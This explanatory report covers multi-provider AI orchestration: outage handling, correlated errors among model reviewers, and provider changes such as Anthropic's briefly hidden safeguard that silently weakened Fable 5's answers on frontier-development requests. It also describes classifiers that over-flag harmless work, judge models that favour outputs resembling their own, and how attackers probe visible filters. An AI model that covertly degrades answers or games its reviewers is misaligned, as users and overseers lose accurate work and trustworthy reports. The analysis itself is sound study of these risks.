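On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had trouble within a few hours. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that morning that outages were common but that it was unusual for all three to fail at once. *AI meltdown* (Tech Newsday, 2024) described a similar morning in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed.

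The table gives the September times in UTC, from the companies' status pages and statements except in the case of Gemini.

| Service | Start | End | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, including its API | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok, including its API in two US regions | 13:30 | about 17:05 | Outage at a Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | fix at 15:17, closed at 16:55 | A routing error |
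| Gemini (unconfirmed) | about 14:45 | about 15:15 | None; Google listed no incident |

The Gemini row is based on user complaints and outside monitoring. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* treats it as less firmly established because neither Google's public statements nor its service history mentioned a problem.

The infrastructure providers usually suspected when several services fail together were working. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found no reported downtime at Amazon, Microsoft or Google's clouds, and Cloudflare told the publication that its services were running normally. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, blamed its own computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported. SpaceXAI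 did not name the affected partners, but Anthropic is one of its compute partners. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX securities filing from May, according to which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the company's Colossus data centres in Memphis.

Claude and Grok could still have failed minutes apart by chance. Anthropic posted 21 major incidents in the 59 days of January and February. At that rate, the chance that one starts within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is about 0.35%. The real chance is higher, because incidents tend to cluster in working hours and people notice coincidences after the fact. The posted times are for the notices, which can lag behind the faults, so Claude's slightly earlier start does not rule Memphis out. A shared cause seems more likely than not, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public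 confirmation of one.

ChatGPT's problems look separate. They began more than an hour later, and OpenAI attributed them to an internal routing error. Some users suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but the routing error neither supports that nor rules it out. The reported Gemini problems began and ended within two minutes of the main ChatGPT fault. That timing would fit a rush of ChatGPT users to Gemini, but also an undisclosed network fault.

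The outages that morning were probably less serious for operators of orchestration systems than the headlines suggested. The published lists of affected OpenAI products include ChatGPT and Codex but no API components, and orchestrators call the API. A pool with Claude, Grok and GPT may therefore have had one working provider throughout. A pool with only Claude and Grok had no fully working provider for about two hours and 46 minutes. If both providers are otherwise available 99.5% of the time, one such morning accounts for about 6% of each one's yearly downtime, so it is plausible to assume that a tenth of their downtime is shared.

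### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

When a worker fails, the orchestrator first has to detect the failure. An error code shows it immediately, but a worker may simply not reply, so engineers set a timeout, a limit on how long the orchestrator waits. The limit is hard to choose for language models because a difficult question can take minutes to answer. If it is too short, the orchestrator abandons good answers that the provider may still charge for. But with a limit of two minutes and three attempts, the loan officer waits six minutes on a dead endpoint before the orchestrator tries anything else.

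After a failure, the orchestrator usually tries again, since many faults are brief or affect only some of a provider's machines. In one incident, OpenAI accidentally removed some routing configuration while updating an internal service, and successful ChatGPT conversation requests fell by about 35%. Three attempts would leave only 4% of requests unanswered if each had an independent 35% chance of failing, but attempts are rarely that independent because a retry helps only if it reaches healthy machines.

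Retries also add traffic when a service is already failing, as they did in OpenAI's incident. An orchestrator that makes up to four attempts per request sends four times its normal traffic during a complete outage. If the bank's application, its orchestrator and its gateway each make up to four attempts, a single request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. When thousands of customers retry this way, they cause a retry storm, which can keep a recovering service down. Engineers therefore let only one layer retry and make it wait longer each time, for instance one second, then two, four and eight. They also add a small random delay so that customers don't all retry at the same moment.

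A circuit breaker stops the orchestrator from sending requests to a worker after a set number of failures. After a pause of, say, 30 seconds, the orchestrator sends one test request and resumes normal traffic if it succeeds. The threshold is hard to set. A breaker that trips after five consecutive failures works well in a complete outage, but when 35% of requests fail at random, the chance that any given five in a row all fail is only about 1 in 190. A breaker that measures the share of failures over the last minute would detect this problem sooner. Neither version detects a worker that responds promptly with bad answers.

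### Switching to another provider

Once the breaker opens, the orchestrator can send the work to a fallback. Many other operators may do the same during the outage, and Tauschek warns that automatic switching can overload the remaining service when everyone needs it. If all of Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI during an outage, OpenAI's load would nearly triple, taking Menlo Ventures' spending shares as a rough measure of traffic. Not every customer has a fallback, but a provider is unlikely to keep enough spare hardware for an increase that large.

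A switch to a backup can also fail because providers cap how many requests or tokens each customer may send per minute. If the bank normally sends 600 requests a minute to its main provider and the backup allows it only 100, the backup will refuse five out of six requests after the switch. The bank has to arrange the larger allowance beforehand and regularly send the backup some traffic to catch problems such as expired credentials.

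Work that changes something outside the system is harder to repeat safely. Suppose the bank's drafting model orders a report from a credit agency, and the connection breaks before the orchestrator receives the confirmation. If the orchestrator starts the step again, the bank may pay twice and the bakery's credit record may show two enquiries. The usual remedy is to attach a unique number to each action so that the agency's software can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The orchestrator should build this number from the loan application and the step rather than the wording of the order, because a second model will probably word it differently. For long tasks, the orchestrator should also save its progress outside the provider's systems so that the fallback can continue from the last completed step.

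All of this often runs in a gateway, and the system can then be no more available than the gateway itself. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, twice the 4.4 hours from shared failures among the three providers. It may also run in the same cloud as one of the workers. Fugu's customers face this risk because Sakana AI can replace a failed worker, but customers have no way around a failure of Sakana AI's own endpoint. An operator can reduce the risk by running two gateways in different places, or by keeping its own accounts with the providers and a simple direct connection to each.

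### What a successful fallback changes

An availability chart counts a request as a success if any model answered it. But the bank's engineers probably wrote and adjusted their instructions for the usual model. The backup may format figures or call tools differently, refuse questions that the usual model accepts, or apply the lending policy more strictly. Tauschek recommends testing the backup in advance on real requests, including its structured output, tool use, safety rules, speed and cost, and checking where it processes the data.

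Monthly averages will hide the difference. Suppose the usual drafting model makes a serious error in 5% of assessments and the backup in 12%. If the backup handles 0.5% of the work, the overall error rate rises only from 5% to 5.035%, which nobody will notice. But a bakery whose application arrives during the outage faces more than twice the usual risk of a serious error. The bank should mark these files in the trace and have someone review them again.

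A fallback can also weaken the review. In the arrangement that cut downtime to 39 minutes a year, the reviewing provider takes over drafting when the drafting provider fails. If it uses the same model for both jobs, that model reviews its own draft and may repeat its own mistakes. The workflow keeps running, but the loan officer receives a file that looks reviewed even though the review was weaker than usual.

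For loan files, the bank's simpler option is to queue the application and wait. The September outages lasted under four hours and Anthropic's in March under ten, and a bakery can usually wait until the next day for a decision on €200,000. A chat service for the bank's customers can't wait that long, so it would benefit more from a second provider, or from a small open-weight model on the bank's own computers, which would keep working through an outage at any provider. If a provider withdraws access for legal or commercial reasons, the interruption may last much longer than loan applications can wait.

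## Do models from different companies catch each other's mistakes?

A review panel protects the bank only against mistakes that its members don't share. Suppose the bank replaces its single reviewing model with three from different providers, and each model gives the wrong verdict on 10% of drafts, by passing a bad one or objecting to a good one. If their errors are independent, there is a 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% chance that exactly two are wrong and a 0.1³ = 0.1% chance that all three are. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of drafts.

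Now suppose that all three are right or wrong together in 40% of cases and vote independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2.8% = 5.7% of the time. That is still better than one reviewer, but about double the 2.8% error rate when all votes are independent. Unanimous mistakes increase far more, as these figures for 1,000 loan files show.

| Outcome | Independent errors | 40% of outcomes shared |
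| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority wrong | 28 | 57 |
| Reviewers disagree | 270 | 162 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 41 |

If the loan officer looks closely only at files where the reviewers disagree, she gets fewer warnings but misses 41 wrong verdicts instead of one.

In this simple model, the 40% is also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. A correlation of 0 means one reviewer's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means they always err on the same files. Researchers have measured this correlation and several related quantities for real models.

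### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and 349 on another run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measures how often they picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On Helm, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

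Models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter baseline to account for this. The study put questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each, and estimated each pair's chance agreement partly from the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same question. On its scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. The averages ran from 0.09 for the pairs that wrote most differently to 0.17 for those that wrote most alike. So models share more mistakes than tempting options explain, but the excess is moderate. The bank has to worry about any draft that leads all three reviewers into the same mistake, whatever the reason, so the correction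 matters less to it than to researchers.

Another measure, error consistency, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy would match in this way on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing only models from different developers with similar accuracy, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

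Work on newer models points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences: does the second follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation ρ between *k* judges into a number of effective votes:

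*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With *k* = 9 and ρ = 0.39, this gives 2.2 effective votes. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) got only about two effective votes from 32 judges on the same family of tasks.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, a panel similar to the one the bank would rent. Each model picked the better of two responses in 400 comparisons. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes provided as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Using judges from different companies made almost no difference to the correlation. Across six leading models, it averaged 0.42 for pairs of models from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

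With correlations this high, a majority vote often does no better than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), included in the table, tested 15 models. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

| Panel and task | Majority vote correct | Best single member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |
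| Kohli's nine judges, first set of sentences | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli's nine judges, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli's nine judges, choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, better response | 93.3% | about 93% |

The comparison puts panels at a slight disadvantage, since nobody knows for certain beforehand which member will be best. But an operator with about a hundred past cases can usually make a good guess.

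Errors in the answer key can also look like shared errors. If 5% of the labels in Hossain and colleagues' test were wrong, three judges that made independent errors on another 3% of pairs would show a correlation of almost 0.6. The estimate of 0.56 may therefore be too high, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels could distort their estimates. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) is less exposed to this problem because Li and Hai planted the errors themselves in two of their four tasks, checking mathematics and reviewing code. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. For open-weight models from different families, they estimate a correlation of about 0.6 between the hidden scores behind the votes. For reviewers that err 10% of the time, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between the errors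 themselves, not far from the 0.4 in the bank example. Under Li and Hai's model, even an infinitely large panel of such reviewers would get 4.9% of cases wrong.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, while the other models it tested averaged 0.90 among themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The models had to predict uncertain events, so some shared error was inevitable. These correlations vary so widely that the bank can't assume a published figure holds for loan files.

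### Why the mistakes coincide

Researchers know much more about what correlates with shared errors than about what causes them. In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, two models from the same company agree on their errors about 2 points more often than other pairs. Accuracy is more strongly associated with agreement. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models. A bank that picks the best model from each of three leading companies is therefore choosing models that tend to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested whether harder questions explain why more accurate models share more errors and found only a slight effect.

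Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. One Google model and one from Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

The most obvious explanation is overlapping training data, since every large model is trained on much of the same public internet and presumably picks up the same misconceptions. Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, which could pass on the original model's mistakes. Both are plausible, but none of these experiments isolates either one.

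Post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, may also make models' mistakes more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models that had gone through this stage. Hossain and colleagues tried to produce the effect by training three small models with a common reinforcement-learning method, but the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. They trained for only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of months of post-training at a large company.

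Shared benchmarks may contribute too, though this is also conjecture. If all developers test their models on the same questions and fix the failures they find, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones those tests miss.

Some shared errors may come from the task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same errors in two different kinds of judge. It lists unstated conventions, overly literal reading and shared training among the possible causes, but its data can't show which are responsible. If the bank's lending policy doesn't say how to treat a loan from the owner's family, three reviewers may all make the same wrong guess. In that case, clarifying the policy would help more than adding a fourth reviewer.

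### When one model judges another

A reviewer without an answer key has to rely on its own view of the right answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues found a similar preference without using the judge's own test answers as the answer key. Nine judges decided whether free-text answers from 39 models were right, and they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84. More accurate models also earn higher scores, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, which left correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In one example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen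 model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Stopping models from judging their own work does not remove this bias.

Judges that can read each other's answers may also abandon their own. According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a model in a debate is most likely to drop a correct answer when no other participant agrees with it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a review of work on persuasion between models, cites findings that a model can abandon correct reasoning when it disagrees with a capable peer or one it takes for an expert. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models also change their answers when asked to reconsider. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore includes a comparison in which the model reconsiders without seeing its peers' answers.

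Agreement after a debate can also be shallow. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of open-weight models that had switched to the majority's answer, and found that some still represented the premise behind their original answer. Strengthening that representation restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in a Gemma model. The bank can't run this test on closed models, but it can have each reviewer give a verdict before seeing the others' and keep those first verdicts in the trace.

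Confidence is a poor guide to which reviewer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed 15 of 46 science questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. Both gave these answers with high confidence. The counts are small, and the result for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant.

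The step that combines the answers can then lose a correct one. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of those cases and wrong in the other 511, so always siding with the dissenter would produce far more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the full debates and let it overrule the majority. It made 70 good reversals and 94 bad ones, which left the system less accurate than simple voting.

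A small statistical program did better, with 39 good reversals and nine bad ones. It relied mainly on features of the debate, such as who changed position and how much support each side received. Its advantage is probably overstated because the researchers tuned it separately for each set of questions. With one setting for all six sets, its net gain fell from 1.7% of questions to 1.1%. It also has to be trained on past debates with known answers.

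Larger discussions have the same weakness. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 medical cases in which several AI agents played specialists and agreed on an answer. The final answer suppressed a correct minority view in 5.1% of cases and gave too much weight to an agent's assigned authority in 28.8%. In 98.4% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. An AI auditor identified these failures. When tested on 400 examples, it raised 48 false alarms and missed six failures, so the rates may be somewhat high.

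Li and Hai recommend setting the number of votes required according to what each kind of mistake costs, so the bank doesn't have to use a majority. In their tests, this lowered the expected loss by about 13% compared with majority voting, and by 16% when they also accounted for the measured correlations. Passing a bad loan assessment costs the bank far more than sending back a good one, so it could let a single objection stop a draft. With 40% of outcomes shared, this would let through 4.1% of bad drafts, down from 5.7% under majority voting, but it would also stop 20% of good drafts, up from 5.7%.

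### When a second provider does help

The strongest evidence for using a different model as a reviewer comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks, with one model solving problems and another accepting or rejecting the solutions. They measured the reviewer's benefit as the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the solver's accuracy.

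Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the reviewer accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the reviewer also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the solver and accepts 80% of wrong solutions, the gain is only 3 points.

Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own work, somewhat more from a reviewer in the same family, and most from one in a different family. The gain was smaller when the solver and reviewer were more similar. Strong models were particularly lenient towards solutions from their own family. This is good evidence against using one model for both drafting and reviewing. However, the largest models tested had 72 billion parameters, and the leading closed models may differ less from one another.

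Closed models can also correct each other, as when GPT found the bug Opus had missed in Fugu's workflow. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared panels of three judges on 243 examples of AI agents' behaviour. The two most accurate panels each had one judge from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google, while panels with two judges from the same company ranked lower. This ranking is suggestive at best because there were so few examples. The panel the researchers chose was right on 74.7% of cases.

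A panel can gain more from mixing levels of ability than from mixing companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five of the small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, even though the small models averaged only 66%. But this more independent panel was still less accurate than a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok, which reached 93.3% on the same examples.

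Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, removing strong models that duplicated each other. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. Choosing judges this way requires cases with known answers.

The bank can produce such cases by planting errors in 200 old files and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If each reviewer misses 10%, about two files would get past both if their errors were independent, and about nine if their errors had a correlation of 0.4. That difference is large enough to detect, and the test costs far less than paying for a redundant reviewer for a year.

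### Checks that don't need a different model

A panel that is given only the draft and the extracted figures works from any mistakes in those figures. Suppose the bakery's accounts show €500,000 in assets, €180,000 in equity and €320,000 in liabilities, but the extraction model drops a zero and outputs €32,000 for the liabilities.

A few lines of ordinary code would catch it. Liabilities and equity must add up to assets, and €32,000 plus €180,000 is only €212,000. The orchestrator can run this check on every file with very little computation and, if it fails, stop the process before the drafting model starts. It can also recompute each ratio in the assessment. Recomputing can't detect a figure that is wrong but consistent, such as a bank loan that the extraction model recorded as money owed to suppliers.

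Someone or something has to check the figures against the source document. The bank could require the extraction model to give a page and line for each figure, and show the loan officer that part of the scan beside it. It could also send the scan to a second extraction model and compare the results, although both models may misread the same smudged digit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, since consensus didn't provide it. The bank also needs the credit agency's report, because even a perfect reading of the bakery's accounts can't reveal a loan that the bakery left out.

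When workers write software, the equivalent check is to run it, because a crash reveals a fault even if every reviewer approved the program. But tests cover only the situations someone thought of, and a model that writes both the program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. The bank's engineers should therefore write at least some of the expected results themselves, using the lending policy and a few files they work through by hand.

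## What can a provider change in a worker, and does the caller learn of it?

The files that the bank's engineers work through by hand stay useful after launch, because a worker that handles them correctly in March may fail on them in June even though the bank has changed nothing. This is an example of drift, which is any change over time in how an endpoint behaves, announced or not. A provider can also refuse a single request, pass it to another model or deliberately weaken the answer, while handling the next request as usual.

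Practice varies between providers, but this is roughly what a customer can expect to learn.

| Change | What providers tend to disclose | What the caller sees in the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version behind a general name | Release notes | The version, if the returned name includes it |
| Retirement of a version | A date, with notice | An error after that date |
| New serving software or hardware | Little, unless something goes wrong | Usually nothing |
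| Compression of the model | Rarely anything for closed models | Nothing |
| New hidden instructions | Sometimes the text used in the provider's own apps | Different behaviour, unexplained |
| Retuned safeguard classifiers | Sometimes an announcement | More refusals or fewer |
| Refusal of one request | General rules | A refusal code, or ordinary text declining the task |
| Rerouting of one request | General rules | Another model's name, if the provider reports it |
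| Deliberately weakened answer | A paragraph in a long document, in the best-known case | Nothing |

### What a pinned version keeps fixed

Many providers sell a model under a general name, such as "gpt-4", and can switch that name to a newer version at any time. They also offer pinned versions, whose names they promise will always refer to the same model.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, the June programs did better than the March ones. A person reading the answers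 would hardly have noticed the marks, but an orchestrator that passed the code straight to the next step would have failed. At the end of June, OpenAI switched customers who called plain "gpt-4" to the June version, while those who had pinned the March version could adapt first.

Pinning a version only postpones the change, because providers eventually retire old versions. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model and to name an earliest retirement date. Claude Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November 2026, and its earliest retirement date is 9 November 2027, according to a software directory entry, TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A bank that adopted the model at launch has at least a year before it must move to another.

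Moving to a newer model can require new instructions as well as a new model name. If the bank had told its reviewing model to check every figure twice, that instruction could make a newer model perform worse. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that verification instructions written for earlier models make Claude Opus 5 check its work too much, and that Anthropic advises developers to remove them.

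A pinned name also covers less than it seems to. It identifies the model's weights, but the provider can still change the classifiers around them. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers at least three times in its first two months, under the same model name:

- In June, it replaced a hidden safeguard with a visible one that flagged more requests.
- When Fable 5 returned from a suspension under US export controls, it had a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges.
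- In August, an update cut the number of biology requests that fell back to another model by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The August update reached Anthropic's own services first and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. Two operators who called the same model through different clouds that month could have seen very different refusal rates.

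### Changes in how the provider runs the model

A provider can make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. A moderate cut in precision often reduces accuracy only slightly, but the errors it adds can be mostly on difficult tasks, and an operator who tests only easy ones won't find them. Companies that sell closed models seldom disclose the precision they use. Operators have more control over open-weight models, because several companies host the same model. OpenRouter, for example, lets customers exclude hosts that store the weights below a chosen precision.

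Serving faults can do more damage than compression. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic explained why Claude's answers had worsened for some users in August and early September. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users kept getting worse answers while others noticed nothing.

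Another fault occasionally made the model pick very unlikely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The last fault was in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. It sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers can't check that claim, but Anthropic's account shows that quality can fall for weeks without the company deciding to lower it and without a new model name.

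*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) mentions a new wave of complaints about Claude Code in 2026, after Anthropic quietly made changes that developers said had degraded the tool. In an explanation published that April, Anthropic again listed three causes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It had also tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but the change cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Finally, a new hidden instruction to write less had reduced the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic undid all three changes.

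According to Anthropic, customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected. An operator that uses a finished product like Claude Code as a worker depends on more of the provider's decisions than one that calls the model directly, because the provider also controls the default settings, memory and standing instructions. If the bank calls the model directly, it can at least set these itself and record when they change.

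### What happened to flagged requests in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a safety document, explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Fable 5 adds classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's answers to train another model).

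In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered a flagged request instead of Fable, and the user saw a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocked the request and returned a reason, and the customer got an answer only after setting up a fallback. The bank's engineers could therefore have tried a prompt in the app, got a good answer from Opus, and then had the same prompt blocked in the live system.

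Anthropic favoured coverage over precision in its classifiers so that it could launch sooner, and they caught many harmless requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. The remaining sessions were not evenly spread among users, and a biology laboratory might have triggered the classifiers constantly while a law firm never did.

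The original system card also described a safeguard that users could not see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reproduces the passage. When a request concerned frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train large language models or designing chips for them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The card named three possible methods:

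- altering the text of the request
- adding steering vectors, numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- adding a small set of specially trained weights

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected could be much higher for those organisations. If all the weakened answers went to 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%.

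Suppose a start-up that designs chips for training AI models had applied to the bank for a loan, and the drafting model had to assess its technical plan. The classifier might have mistaken this task for chip design. The bank would then have received a fluent but deliberately weaker assessment, correctly labelled as Fable 5's work. A reviewing model from another provider might have caught some of the errors, but nobody would have known their cause.

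### The arguments about secrecy

Anthropic had two reasons for the restriction itself. First, it worried about speeding up other developers whose safety measures might not match the power of their systems. Second, its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contractual ban is least likely to stop the people most willing to break it.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only when it ended it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which allowed a quick launch with few false alarms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that automated attacks try thousands of variations of a request and learn from each one that gets blocked, so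 an attacker learns much less if the model simply gives a slightly worse answer. The essay also questions this defence, asking why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity and biology safeguards too, since misuse there seems more dangerous.

Some critics accepted restrictions in principle. Interconnects, the newsletter of the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, described the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and objected to the hidden one. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly called Anthropic's reasons for the restriction legitimate but its initial implementation a serious mistake. Others objected to the restriction itself. Goldman reported that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI told his followers that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's,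 which he said would increase the imbalance of power.

For an operator, the most serious objection is that customers can't report false alarms they never see. When Anthropic openly refuses a harmless request, the customer can complain, and such complaints have helped the company improve its filters. According to the essay, a hidden safeguard could also gradually cover more topics, and safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, could not tell whether it affected them. The uncertainty affected far more people than the 0.03% figure suggests, because anyone working near these topics now had another possible explanation for every bad answer.

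Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". After that, flagged requests in this category fell back to Opus 4.8 with a notice in the apps, or returned a reason for the refusal through the API. Anthropic rewrote the relevant section of the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a changelog. The company told Goldman that the new policy might mean more false alarms for users while it refined the classifiers. One reader of the essay soon reported being switched to Opus 4.8 after asking for help with faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

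Operators should still prefer the visible version, even if it raises more false alarms, because they can count those alarms, send the work elsewhere or choose another provider.

### The rules for Fable now

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is again the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.2, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, adds that Anthropic now looks for patterns across many requests as well as judging single responses. Companies that object can run this monitoring on their own infrastructure, though that option is still in a private test.

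Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the detailed rules for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and several smaller Claude models. It doesn't mention Fable 5.2, which probably follows the same rules. The rules no longer provide for weakening a model without telling the caller. Instead, the caller receives a refusal, either with no category or with one of five: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms.

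Engineers can miss these refusals because the API returns them as successful responses. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the orchestrator gets a success code and an empty answer, which the circuit breaker from the outage example would count as a working service. To detect the refusal, the orchestrator has to read the field that gives the reason the answer stopped. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes two other kinds of refusal that the orchestrator must also handle: an error code for invalid input, and a polite paragraph in which the model itself declines. The paragraph is the hardest to catch because the software receives it like any other answer.

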